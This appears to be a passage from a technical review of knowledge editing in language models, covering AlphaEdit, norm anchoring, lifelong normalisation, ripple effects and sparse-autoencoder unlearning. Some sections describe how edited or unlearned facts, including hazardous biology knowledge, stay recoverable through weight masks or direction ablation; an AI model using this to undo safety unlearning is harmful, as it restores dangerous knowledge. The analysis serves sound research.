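For a small example, suppose that the stored keys are $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$. Only the third direction is unused, so $P$ keeps the third coordinate and sets the others to zero. The edited subject has the key $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$. Leaving out the two penalty terms, the update has to multiply the third coordinate by 1.25 to deliver the whole change, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. The table compares this with a plain rank-one edit that treats all directions alike:

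| Key | Share of the change, plain edit | Share of the change, with projection |
|---|---|---|
| Edited subject, (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 100% | 100% |
| Stored key, (1, 0, 0) | 60% | 0% |
| Stored key, (0, 1, 0) | 0% | 0% |
| Key missing from the sample, (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 64% | 100% |

The projection fully protects the stored keys, but it can increase the change to a key missing from the sample. It also prevents any edit to a subject with the key $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, because $P$ maps that key to zero.

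In a real model, the stored keys may use every direction at least slightly. AlphaEdit therefore treats a direction as unused when the keys use it less than a set threshold, so the protection is only approximate. Gathering the statistics is also slow and must be repeated for every new model. Eskandar and colleagues put the time at roughly 56 hours on one GPU for Llama 3 8B, based on 100,000 samples of existing knowledge.

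AlphaEdit lasted much longer than MEMIT in the tests by Liu and colleagues, collapsing after about 4,000 edits in Llama 3 8B and 17,000 in GPT-J. After 1,500 edits, Llama 3 8B's overall score was 81.8 with the edits in the usual order but only 54.7 when those that needed the largest values came first. This is as expected from the feedback loop, since early large values enlarge the matrix for all later edits.

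### Fixing the length of the value

Norm anchoring, which Liu and colleagues propose, is a direct attempt to break that loop. Before editing begins, they make 1,000 trial edits to the original model and record the typical length $\tau$ of the new values. During editing, they rescale each new value $\hat v$ to that length without changing its direction:

$$v_{\text{new}} = \frac{\tau}{\lVert \hat v\rVert}\,\hat v$$

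New values can then no longer grow with the matrix. If $\tau$ is 2, an edit increases the matrix's norm when the old value is shorter than 2 and reduces it when the old value is longer. Old values get longer as the norm grows, so more edits reduce it and it levels off.

Anchoring prevented collapse through all 20,877 CounterFact edits in both Llama 3 8B and GPT-J when added to AlphaEdit. It only postponed collapse, from about 400 edits to 1,500, when added to MEMIT in Llama 3 8B. Growth therefore contributes to collapse but isn't the only cause. Anchoring limits the length of what the editor writes but not how much of it reaches other keys.

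Anchoring doesn't appear to work by weakening the edits. In 1,000 separate edits to fresh copies of Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit scored 88.0 overall without anchoring and 89.4 with it. The exact length isn't critical, since values of $\tau$ from 4.6 to 6.0 changed the score after 4,000 edits by less than one point.

Models that avoided collapse were still damaged. After all 20,877 edits, Llama 3 8B preferred the new answer for 98.0% of the edited facts and 82.7% of reworded prompts. But its neighbourhood score had fallen from 89.8% to 60.4%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-J's fell from 83.7% to 60.8%.

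### Normalising across edits

UltraEdit and RLEdit, both from 2025, are built for very long series of edits. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, noticed that the two methods share a step, which they call lifelong normalisation. For each fact, these editors calculate a gradient $v$, which shows how the layer's output should change to make the new answer more likely. They also keep a running mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the gradients from all edits so far. Each coordinate of the gradient is then standardised:

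$$\tilde v = \frac{v - m}{\sigma}$$

UltraEdit calculates the weight change directly from the standardised gradients, while RLEdit first passes them through a small trained network. Both methods penalise large changes in their last step.

Subtracting the mean removes whatever the edits have in common. Suppose four facts have the gradients $(10, 1)$, $(10, -1)$, $(11, 0)$ and $(9, 0)$. All four point in nearly the same direction, so the edits would keep pushing the weights the same way. Subtracting their mean, $(10, 0)$, leaves $(0, 1)$, $(0, -1)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$. Most pairs are now perpendicular, and no two point in the same direction. When Ma and colleagues made 20,000 edits to GPT-J, successive updates were nearly perpendicular with normalisation but not without it.

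The StableEdit paper reports that later edits in a series worked better when the earlier ones had been made first than when editing started halfway through. It attributes this to better estimates of the mean and standard deviation. StableEdit therefore starts with some warm-up edits. It also corrects for correlations between coordinates instead of scaling each one separately. Using medical facts for the warm-up instead of facts like those in the test changed the scores by an average of only 0.43 points.

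StableEdit inserted 500,000 facts into the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, 100 at a time. Final accuracy on the edited questions was 72.4%, compared with 69.0% for UltraEdit and 24.9% for the unedited model. All 500,000 edits take about 14 hours with StableEdit, at 0.10 seconds per edit, and would take about 35 days with AlphaEdit, at 6.0 seconds per edit.

The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the method. Ma and colleagues prove that the updates stay bounded, but only if the distribution of gradients changes more and more slowly. To check this, they show that their running estimates settle, but an average over a growing sample tends to do that anyway. They also report a "dramatic collapse" when they remove normalisation from StableEdit in Mistral 7B. But accuracy in that test was 39.1%, the same as before any editing, so the edits had failed rather than damaged the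 model.

### Whether the problem is solved

The table compares the methods on Llama 3 8B. The first three rows come from Liu and colleagues, who made CounterFact edits one at a time, except for the preparation time, which comes from Eskandar and colleagues. The last row comes from Ma and colleagues, who edited the instruction-tuned version in batches of 100, using different facts. General ability means performance on short language tasks such as judging sentiment or whether one sentence follows from another.

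| Method | Edits | General ability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECT | Collapse at about 400 | Near zero within about 4,000 edits | 8.2 seconds per edit |
| AlphaEdit | Collapse at about 4,000 | Near zero within about 4,000 edits | 6.8 seconds per edit, after 56 hours of preparation |
| AlphaEdit with anchoring | No collapse in 20,877 | Mostly stable, but worse at recognising paraphrases | As for AlphaEdit, plus 8 minutes of trial edits |
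| StableEdit | No collapse in 500,000 | Close to the original, tested up to 30,000 edits | 0.10 seconds per edit |

Rapid collapse is no longer inevitable for these models. It is less clear whether a model can absorb thousands of edits without serious side effects, partly because results for the same method vary so much. Liu and colleagues made about 19,000 zsRE edits with AlphaEdit, one at a time, and measured 22% accuracy in Llama 3 8B and 86% in GPT-J. Ma and colleagues made 20,000 edits in batches of 100 and measured 86% in the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, 50% in GPT-J and 0% in Mistral 7B. Batching alone can't explain the difference, since accuracy was higher with batches in Llama 3 but lower in GPT-J.

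Lifelong normalisation also does much worse on CounterFact, which is not part of any of the four main datasets Ma and colleagues used. When Liu and colleagues inserted CounterFact's false statements into Llama 3 8B one by one, UltraEdit made the new answer more probable than the old one in only 60% of cases, and RLEdit in 65%. Neighbourhood scores were below 50%. Editing one fact at a time explains some of the decline, but UltraEdit reached 78% on zsRE under the same conditions. Neither group tested the other's new method.

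The two studies tested models with up to eight billion weights, so they don't show whether the methods work in much larger ones. Hu and colleagues found that keys overlap less in larger models, which should reduce leakage. But runaway growth depends on the lengths of the values, so it could still happen.

AlphaEdit is also limited by the number of directions in a layer. The three-dimensional example has only one free direction, so a second edit, to a subject with the key $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$, would have to use the same direction as the first. The projected update would change both outputs by the same amount, so the editor could satisfy one edit at the expense of the other or compromise between them.

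Each MLP layer in Llama 3 8B has 14,336 neurons, so its keys have at most that many independent directions, and AlphaEdit leaves only some of them free. The 20,877 edits made with anchoring must have shared directions, yet the new answer still ranked above the old one 98% of the time. Running out of separate directions doesn't seem to cause a collapse by itself. It is also unlikely to explain why AlphaEdit without anchoring collapsed after 4,000 edits, since the projection was the same in both cases.

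Crowding might instead contribute to the loss of accuracy on neighbouring subjects. Researchers could test this by repeating the same series of edits, with anchoring, at different values of AlphaEdit's threshold, which changes the number of free directions. If crowding contributes, the neighbourhood score should fall sooner when fewer directions are free.

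## Why edits spread to related facts and leave the old fact recoverable

If an edit changes the Eiffel Tower's location in a model from Paris to Rome, current methods often fail to update related facts, such as the tower's country, and disturb facts that should stay the same, such as its height. The old fact also remains in the model, and researchers have recovered it by deleting a small part of the edited weights.

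### What should change when the Eiffel Tower moves

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "ripple effects" for the changes that follow from an edit. Its test, RippleEdits, is built from 4,000 edits to facts in Wikidata, a public database. The table illustrates the test's main criteria with the Eiffel Tower and gives ROME's accuracy on each kind of question in GPT-2 XL. The figure for other names is the lowest for any editor and model tested.

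| Kind of question | Example | Right answer after the edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | Italy, not France | 26.5% |
| Fact about the new answer | Which river flows through the Eiffel Tower's city? | The Tiber, not the Seine | 37.9% |
| Indirect reference to the subject | Where is the tower named after Gustave Eiffel? | Rome, not Paris | 37.7% |
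| Another name for the subject | Where is La Tour Eiffel? | Rome, not Paris | 86.8% or more |
| Independent fact about the subject | How tall is the Eiffel Tower? | No change | 37.6% |

Another criterion covers relations that can have several answers. For example, adding a brother to the singer Prince's family shouldn't make the model forget his sister.

It isn't always clear which related facts an edit should change. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, imagine an edit that gives Michael Jordan's 1998 basketball award to Reggie Miller, and ask whether the model should then believe that Miller played for Jordan's team. RippleEdits mostly avoids such cases by testing only facts within two steps of the edit in the database and using fixed rules to decide which should change.

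### How often editors get the consequences right

Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits, and asked a question only if the model could already produce the other facts needed to answer it. Even so, average accuracy with ROME, MEMIT and MEND was 38% to 66%, depending on the model and the set of edits. Accuracy was lower for popular subjects, perhaps because they have more related facts to update. After ROME edits, GPT-J got 53.8% of logical consequences right for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones.

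Models handle these consequences much better when the new fact is in the prompt. In one test, Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and began the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact. The 7-billion-parameter Llama scored about 29 points higher on average this way than after a ROME edit. Since the same model can often reason correctly from a fact in the prompt, many of ROME's failures must come from how it stores the fact.

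Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, used RippleEdits to test five editors on GPT-J:

| Editor | Consequences the model got right | Facts that changed but should not have |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| MEMIT | 58.2% | 65.9% |
| PMET | 58.9% | 66.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| GLAME | 68.2% | 54.5% |
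| Average | 62.5% | 64.7% |

GLAME, which uses a graph of related facts to plan its edits, did best on both measures. AlphaEdit disturbed the most facts, although it is designed to leave existing keys alone. This is probably because the Eiffel Tower's height, architect and location all share one key, so protecting the keys of other subjects doesn't protect these facts.

Huang and colleagues also grouped the edits by how close the edited key was to the keys of related facts. Facts that should have stayed the same changed more often when their keys were closer to the edited one. Facts that should have changed did so correctly more often when their keys were moderately close, but could do so less often when the keys were very close and the facts needed different answers.

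A simple inequality shows why very close keys cause trouble. If the edited matrix $\hat W$ has to return $v_1$ for $k_1$ and $v_2$ for $k_2$, then

$$\lVert v_1 - v_2\rVert \le \lVert\hat W\rVert\,\lVert k_1 - k_2\rVert$$

where $\lVert\hat W\rVert$ is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. If the keys are 0.1 apart and the values need to be 2 apart, the matrix has to stretch some vector at least 20-fold. Huang and colleagues therefore propose an editor that chooses the values for a group of related facts together, and cancels the edit if it can't find suitable ones. They report improvements of at least 7% on RippleEdits, both in getting consequences right and in preserving other facts.

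### Several edits to one subject

The same problem arises when someone edits several facts about one subject. CounterFact rarely tests this, because it has only 1.1 facts per subject on average. In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) built a dataset that averages 4.9 facts per subject. They compared edits to a single subject with the same number of edits to different subjects in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2 7B. ROME, MEMIT and PMET did much worse when all the edits concerned one subject. Fine-tuning, MEND and Knowledge Neurons, which were generally less effective to begin with, performed about the same in both cases.

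The researchers tested whether later edits were damaging earlier ones by varying only whether the first and last edits in a series shared a subject. When the two edits shared a subject, the first scored much lower at the end of the series. Early edits in a long series are the most vulnerable because each edit can interfere with those before it, as Hu and colleagues show in their derivation.

Duan and colleagues trace the damage to the keys, which represent only the subject. For two facts about the same subject, the keys had a cosine similarity close to 1, meaning they pointed in nearly the same direction. According to the leakage formula, almost all of the second edit therefore reaches the first fact's key.

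Suppose one edit makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome and the next changes the tower's architect. The edited layer can return only one vector for "Eiffel Tower", and the second edit sets that vector to produce the new architect. ROME's objective does not require the vector to produce "Rome" as well.

Inserting both facts at once doesn't solve the problem. If they share the key $k$ and need the changes $r_1$ and $r_2$, MEMIT's formula changes the layer's output for that key by

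$$\Delta k = \frac{s}{1+2s}\,(r_1 + r_2), \qquad s = k^\top C_0^{-1}k$$

The fraction is always below one half, so each fact gets less than half of the change it needs, mixed with an equal share of the change meant for the other fact. Duan and colleagues found that performance also dropped when they inserted facts about one subject as a batch.

### Overlap between different subjects

Edits can also disturb facts with no logical connection to the edited one. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes ripple effects mainly to correlations between a model's internal representations. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, turned this idea into a measure, CLaRE, that estimates before an edit which facts are at risk. For facts $i$ and $j$ it is the cosine similarity

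$$\text{CLaRE}(i,j) = \frac{h_i \cdot h_j}{\lVert h_i\rVert\,\lVert h_j\rVert}$$

where $h$ is the residual stream at the last token of the fact's subject. Baser and colleagues take it from the last of the layers that causal tracing links to factual recall, such as layer 18 in GPT-2 XL.

The researchers tested CLaRE on 1,000 pairs of facts in each of three models, with five editors. They edited one fact in each pair and measured how far the model's logits moved on a question about the other. CLaRE's rank correlation with this movement was 0.80 to 0.92, and its correlation with the change in the log-probability of the right answer was 0.70 to 0.85. An older measure, which compares the gradients of the two facts, had correlations of 0.31 to 0.69.

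Edits had little effect on facts with a score below about 0.7, but the effect rose steeply above that. Baser and colleagues note that 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees and suggest that it marks a geometric boundary. The leakage formula does not predict one, because the share of an edit that reaches another key changes smoothly. A simpler possible explanation is that all these vectors have a large component in common. Most pairs of facts scored between 0.2 and 0.6, so a score above 0.7 may just identify pairs with more in common than usual.

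CLaRE's correlations would probably be lower on random pairs, because the researchers chose pairs to cover a wide range of effects, which tends to raise a correlation. Their layer-by-layer analysis also gives lower correlations for Llama 3, between 0.62 and 0.71 instead of 0.80 to 0.88, although it supposedly uses the same pairs and layer.

Editing one fact doesn't always damage another, even when the pair has a high score. In GPT-2 XL, the capitals of Denmark and Sweden scored 0.88, but moving Denmark's capital to London changed the log-probability of "Stockholm" by only 0.07. Baser and colleagues list several such exceptions, but some of the changes they call minimal are substantial. After an edit to Italy's official language, the log-probability of "Dutch" as the language of the Dutch Republic changed by 2.12, about an eightfold change in probability.

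CLaRE is most useful for choosing which facts to check after an edit. In GPT-J, Kate Winslet's citizenship had an overlap score above 0.7 with 1,257 of the 11,427 facts in the collection. One cluster of overlapping facts covered 397 subjects, and 88% of its links joined facts about different subjects. A test that checks only logically related facts would miss most of those links. The evidence is correlational, so it doesn't establish that the overlap causes the damage.

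### Damage to learned structure

Nishi and colleagues studied how edits damage representations in a small model that they could analyse fully. They invented 2,048 entities and arranged them in three rings, each in a different random order. Each ring had eight relations, such as "two steps clockwise". They trained a two-layer transformer on random walks through these facts, and its internal representations came to form rings too. This structure let the model infer facts it never saw in training. For instance, if B is one step clockwise from A, then A must be one step anticlockwise from B.

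Suppose a ring runs A, B, C, D and so on, and an edit makes D the entity one step clockwise from A. The edit contradicts other facts, such as C being two steps clockwise from A, and no single ring fits both the edit and those facts. Nishi and colleagues found that ROME edits distorted and sometimes destroyed the rings, while the model got worse at recalling and inferring facts about other entities. They call this representation shattering. The further an edit moved a fact around the ring, the greater the distortion.

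Contradictions can't be the whole cause, because correcting facts that the model had learned wrongly also distorted the rings. The researchers saw similar damage in pretrained Llama and Mamba models after edits involving the days of the week, which these models also represent as a ring. Preliminary tests with countries and their cities, which form a tree, gave similar results. If distance matters in the same way there, changing the Eiffel Tower's location to Lyon should do less damage than changing it to Rome. But much of the knowledge in a language model has no such regular structure, so it is unclear how much shattering contributes to the damage from ordinary edits.

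### Is a perfectly local edit possible?

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis, argues that superposition makes some interference unavoidable and limits how many edits a model can take. The argument concerns a matrix $W$ that stores $n$ features in $d$ dimensions by returning the value $v_i$ for each key $w_i$. It makes two main assumptions:

- There are more features than dimensions, so $\alpha = n/d$ is greater than 1.
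- The keys have length 1 and are nearly perpendicular, with $|w_i \cdot w_j| \le c/\sqrt d$ for some constant $c$.

"Perfect generalisation" here means only that the edited key returns exactly its new value, $v_i'$. It doesn't cover rewordings or logical consequences. "Perfect locality" means that every other key still returns its old value. The proof goes as follows:

1. The smallest change that gives feature $i$ its new value is $(v_i' - v_i)\,w_i^\top$. It changes the output for feature $j$ by $(v_i' - v_i)(w_i \cdot w_j)$, or roughly $c/\sqrt d$ of the intended change.
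2. The editor can add a correction to cancel this interference, but the correction must not affect feature $i$. That leaves $d-1$ free numbers in each row of the matrix.
3. Cancelling the interference for every other feature imposes $n-1$ conditions on each row. There are more conditions than free numbers, so a fraction of the features, about $1 - 1/\alpha$, keeps some interference.
4. Multiplying this fraction by the typical interference gives an average disturbance of at least $\frac{c}{\sqrt d}\left(1-\frac1\alpha\right)\lVert v_i'-v_i\rVert$.
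5. If each edit has size $\eta$ and the model can tolerate a total disturbance of $\tau$, the number of edits it can take is

$$K^* = \frac{\tau\sqrt d}{c\,\eta\,(1-1/\alpha)}$$

For Llama 2 7B, Guo uses $d = 4096$, $\alpha = 2.1$, $c = 1.10$, $\eta = 0.87$ and $\tau = 0.1$. These values give 12.8, and Guo recommends retraining the model instead of making more than about 13 edits.

The basic impossibility holds whenever the keys of the other features span the whole space. A change that has no effect on any of those keys must then be zero, so it can't alter feature $i$. The limit of 13 edits is much less certain. Its proof requires a minimum overlap between keys, but the assumption gives only a maximum, and Guo gets the minimum by treating the keys as random.

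The last step also adds up the disturbances as if they all pointed the same way. In Guo's own proof, the variance of the total grows in proportion to the number of edits, so the total's typical size grows with the square root of that number. On that basis, the limit would be about 12.8², or 163 edits.

Guo measured how well Llama 2 7B retained 5,000 trivia facts:

| Edits | Facts retained with ROME | Facts retained with MEMIT |
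|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| 10 | 90.8% | 94.7% |
| 15 | 84.1% | 90.4% |
| 25 | 74.3% | 83.7% |
| 50 | 58.1% | 72.9% |

The decline is steady, with no break near 13. Guo reports that retention falls below 90% at about 15 edits with ROME and 25 with MEMIT, but in the table it does so at about 11 and 16. The match with the predicted limit is also weak evidence, because Guo set the tolerance $\tau$ by looking at when retention on these trivia facts declined. Results from other models are more useful. Predicted limits ranged from 4.7 edits in GPT-2 Small to 13.6 in Mistral 7B, and Guo observed 5 and 14. Wider models seem to tolerate more edits, although they differ from narrower ones in many other ways.

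The theorem may not apply to the matrix that ROME edits. Guo counts the dimensions of the residual stream, but ROME's keys are patterns of activity across the neurons of an MLP layer, and each MLP layer in Llama 2 7B has 11,008 neurons. With $\alpha = 2.1$ and $d = 4096$, the model has about 8,600 features, so each could have its own perpendicular direction in a space of 11,008 dimensions. However, the number of distinct keys could be far higher, and Hu and colleagues found overlapping keys in every layer they examined. Perfect locality is therefore probably impossible in practice, but the limit on the number of edits could be very different from the one the theorem gives.

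### Recovering the old fact

A ROME edit replaces what one layer returns for one key, but other layers may still supply the old fact. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested whether deleting some of the edited weights would recover old facts. They multiplied the edited matrix, entry by entry, by a mask of zeros and ones, which set some weights to zero and left the rest unchanged.

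For each model, they trained one mask on 3,000 separate ROME edits. They trained it to make the original answer more probable than the new one, delete no more than about 10% of the weights, and keep the model's predictions close to those of the unedited model. Then they applied the same mask to 1,700 new edits. For MEMIT, they trained a mask for one of the edited layers on a batch of 1,000 facts and tested it on another 1,000.

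| Editor and model | Weights deleted | Training edits reversed | New edits reversed | Perplexity: original, edited, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% | 17.8, 44.5, 25.7 |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 90% | 79% | 9.5, 9.6, 10.1 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 87% | 68% | 7.4, 8.1, 7.8 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% | 17.8, 17.9, 19.0 |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 87% | 78% | 9.5, 10.8, 12.5 |
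| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 88% | 70% | 7.4, 7.7, 7.7 |

An edit counts as reversed if the old answer becomes more probable than the new one, which could happen just because the mask weakens the new answer. Under a stricter test, the model's top prediction must match its top prediction before the edit, and it did for 60% to 78% of the new edits. The ROME mask also reversed 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama 3.2 for ten kinds of relation that were not in its training data. A mask can't contain the answers to thousands of questions that weren't used to train it, so the model must have kept the old facts.

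To see how the edits worked, the researchers measured how much each layer contributed to the answer's logit. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer contributed 4.55 to the new answer, compared with 0.13 to the original answer in the unedited model. Later attention layers also contributed much more than usual, while the contributions of later MLP layers changed little. In Llama 3.2, the largest increase was in attention layers 19 to 21. The mask removed most or all of these increases.

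Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts instead of overwriting them. In their account, the edit writes a signal so strong that later layers attend to it too much, which masks the original fact. The measurements support the strong signal better than the excess attention, because an attention head that attends exactly as before will still contribute more if the value it copies is larger. However, Holmov and colleagues cite earlier work that found unusually high attention scores for edited subjects.

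Keeping the mask in place during editing reduced ROME's success rate from 98% to 38%. Most edits therefore depend on the masked weights, but these weights aren't always necessary, since 38% of edits still worked. A comparison with a random mask of the same size would show how much of the drop comes from these particular weights.

Recoverable facts are a problem for anyone who uses ROME or MEMIT to remove private or dangerous information from a model with public weights, but they help someone trying to undo a malicious edit.

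### Why the consequences do not follow

Holmov and colleagues argue that suppression also explains why edits fail to carry over to related facts. If "Paris" and everything connected with it are still in the model, a question that bypasses the suppression should still get an answer based on Paris.

The errors that Cohen and colleagues examined only partly fit this explanation. They sorted 200 of ROME's failures in each of three models:

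| Model | Old answer | No answer, such as "unknown" | Other wrong answer or unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| GPT-NeoX | 24% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama | 20.5% | 45% | 34.5% |

Many failures fall outside the first column, so they are not simply old facts resurfacing. The shared key may explain many of these. A question about the Eiffel Tower's country retrieves the same strong vector as a question about its city, but ROME optimized that vector to produce "Rome". It may outweigh the signal for "France" without adding one for "Italy".

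Indirect questions could fail in another way. The phrase "the tower named after Gustave Eiffel" doesn't contain "Eiffel Tower", so it may not produce the edited key. If the model identifies the tower only after the edited layer, the edit has no effect and the model answers "Paris". Sorting failures by question type would test this. Indirect questions should often produce the old answer, while direct questions about the edited subject should more often produce no answer or a wrong one.

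## Whether editing features, neurons or directions is more precise

ROME stores an edit under one key per subject, so an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome can also disturb the model's stored information about the tower's height. A finer target might avoid this, and researchers have tried changing single learned features, single neurons and single directions in the residual stream. Small interventions sometimes change one answer with little visible damage. Larger ones do more damage, and in most direct comparisons prompting or fine-tuning achieves as much or more with less damage.

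### How a sparse autoencoder isolates a feature

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the internal activity of a model whose weights stay fixed. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long list. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give its two steps as

$$z = \sigma(xW_{enc} + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat x = zW_{dec} + b_{dec}$$

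Here $x$ is the model's vector, $z$ lists how strongly each feature is active, and $\hat x$ is the reconstruction. The function $\sigma$ sets every strength below a threshold to zero. Row $f$ of $W_{dec}$, written $d_f$ below, is the direction that feature $f$ adds. Training penalises both the squared reconstruction error and the number of active features, so only a few are active on any token. In one autoencoder for a Gemma model, around 59 of about 16,000 features are active at a time.

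To clamp feature $f$ to a chosen value $\alpha$, an experimenter takes four steps at each token:

1. Compute the feature strengths $z$ and the reconstruction $\hat x$.
2. Record the reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat x$.
3. Replace $z_f$ with $\alpha$ and leave the other strengths alone.
4. Decode the new strengths, add $e$ back, and pass the result to the rest of the model.

Everything except the clamped feature cancels, which leaves

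$$x_{new} = x + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f$$

If the experimenter leaves out the error term, the result is $x - e + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f$. The model then loses whatever the autoencoder failed to capture, even on tokens where feature $f$ is inactive. Suppose $x = (4, 1, 0.5)$ and the features cover only the first two coordinates. Clamping the first feature to 0 gives $(0, 1, 0.5)$ with the error added back and $(0, 1, 0)$ without it.

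Adding the error back prevents that damage, but it can also weaken the edit. If part of the target concept is in $e$, the clamp leaves that part in place. This is plausible because an autoencoder may not find every feature a model uses.

### Clamping a feature and removing a direction

Removing a direction is simpler and needs no autoencoder. For a direction $u$ of length 1, the experimenter replaces each vector $h$ with

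$$h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

Ablating a direction $u$ removes everything along it, including what other features contribute because of superposition. Clamping a feature to zero subtracts only the amount that the encoder attributes to that feature.

The earlier example of three features in two dimensions, arranged as a triangle, shows the difference. Suppose that $A$ and $B$ are both present at strength 1, and that the encoder identifies them perfectly:

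| Vector | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, untouched | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Everything along A's direction removed | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| Feature A clamped to 0 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Feature A clamped to −2 | −2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

Clamping $A$ to 0 leaves exactly the vector for $B$, whereas removing $A$'s direction does not. A good autoencoder could therefore, in principle, make removal cleaner. This advantage disappears when the experimenter pushes the feature below zero. Clamping $A$ to −2 doubles the reading of $B$ and makes $C$ appear, although $C$ was not present. The disturbance to any other feature is proportional to $\alpha - z_f$, so it depends on the clamp value as well as the choice of feature.

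### Removing biology knowledge with features

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from two Gemma models with about two billion weights each, and found that clamping features to zero was not enough. They targeted the knowledge tested by WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only questions that the model answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the four options, which left 172 questions for the older model, Gemma 2B.

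They began with one feature in layer 9 of that model, which responds to text about natural selection, adaptation and mutation. Its strength reached 10.88 on the biology text and 2.6 on ordinary web text. They clamped it only on tokens where it was active, and tested a question about antibiotic resistance in bats whose correct answer was A:

| Clamped value | Answer to the bat question | Effect on other text |
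|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, with probability above 99% | None noticeable |
| −5 | Almost unchanged | Very small |
| −10 to −15 | Starts to shift from A to C | Very small |
| −18 to −20 | C, with probability above 99% | Very small |
| −30 | C | No loss on unrelated exam questions |
| Towards −200 | C | Loss on web text grows by orders of magnitude but stays low |

For this question, there was a range in which the target changed and little else did. Other features active on the same prompt either had no effect on the answer or changed it only with large side effects.

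However, the clamp probably didn't remove any knowledge from the model. Without the knowledge needed to answer, the model should spread its probability over the four options, but it put almost all of it on C. The feature was also most active on the text of option A, the correct answer, which mentions "selective pressure". The clamp may have stopped the model from choosing that option without affecting its knowledge about bats. Reordering the options doesn't rule this out, because the feature would be active on the text of the correct option wherever it appeared. The clamped model got 19 of the 24 orderings wrong, but for other features and questions the number of wrong answers ranged from 2 to 24.

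In Li and Janson's terms, clamping the feature to zero deletes information, while clamping it to −20 mostly spoofs it. The autoencoder never produces a negative strength, so the later layers receive a vector unlike any that the feature normally contributes to. The network might have compensated for the deletion, or other features or layers might have held the same information. Either could explain why deletion had no effect, but the experiment did not test for them.

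Farrell and colleagues tried to remove more of the knowledge by clamping 10, 20 or 50 features at once in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. They picked features that were rare in ordinary text and common in the biology text, and clamped them to values from −1 to −100. Ten features worked best, adding less loss on web text than 20 or 50 did.

The comparison method was RMU, which fine-tunes the weights in three layers to disrupt the model's activations on hazardous text while keeping them the same on ordinary text. At similar levels of unlearning, clamping lowered accuracy on unrelated exam questions more than RMU did, but it seemed to increase loss on web text less. Which method did less collateral damage therefore depended on the measure. One reason might be that the biology features are seldom active on web text, so clamping rarely takes effect there, whereas exam questions on other subjects may activate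 them more often.

Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the feature's own direction mattered. Whenever a biology feature became active, they pushed the model along a randomly chosen feature's direction instead. In Gemma 2 2B, this removed much less of the knowledge and added more loss than the feature's own direction did, but in the older Gemma 2B it worked just as well. In the older model, the encoder seems to have mainly detected biology text, and any large enough push spoiled the answer.

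RMU has a similar weakness. Farrell and colleagues cite work by Arditi and Chughtai, who removed a single direction from all the intermediate activations of a model treated with RMU and found that the model regained a significant fraction of the lost knowledge. Direction removal was precise in this case, but it removed the obstruction that RMU had placed on the knowledge.

### Choosing when to intervene

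If the encoder mainly detects a topic, a better detector should reduce the damage. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) first uses features to classify the whole input, then clamps them only if the input is about the forbidden topic. Farrell and colleagues' method acts whenever a selected feature is active, so a passing mention of mutation in a history question would trigger it.

The paper compares each method at the settings that most reduce accuracy on the hazardous questions while keeping at least 99% of the model's original accuracy on MMLU, the general exam. For clamping without the classifier, the best settings were 5 features and a clamp value of 200 for biology, and 10 features and a value of 500 for cybersecurity. These values are much larger in magnitude than the −20 that flipped the bat question, although feature strengths in different autoencoders aren't directly comparable.

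Keeping 99% of MMLU accuracy is also a lenient condition, since multiple-choice scores can miss damage to a model's writing. A classifier makes the intervention less frequent but no more precise. If it flags a harmless immunology question as dangerous, the clamp still applies at full strength. With or without the classifier, the hazardous knowledge stays in the weights, so anyone who can run the model without the clamp can still reach it.

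### How steering compares with prompting and fine-tuning

Steering adds a direction to the model's activations to encourage a behaviour, such as writing about a given subject. The simplest way to find this direction, called difference-in-means, is to subtract the average activation on text without the concept from the average on text with it. The experimenter then replaces the activation $h$ with $h + \alpha w$, where $w$ is the direction and $\alpha$ controls how much of it is added.

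*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with autoencoder features, fine-tuning and prompting on 500 concepts, in the two- and nine-billion-weight versions of Gemma 2. Another language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean. For the steering methods, the researchers tried 14 strengths per concept, picked the best on half of the test instructions and scored it on the other half.

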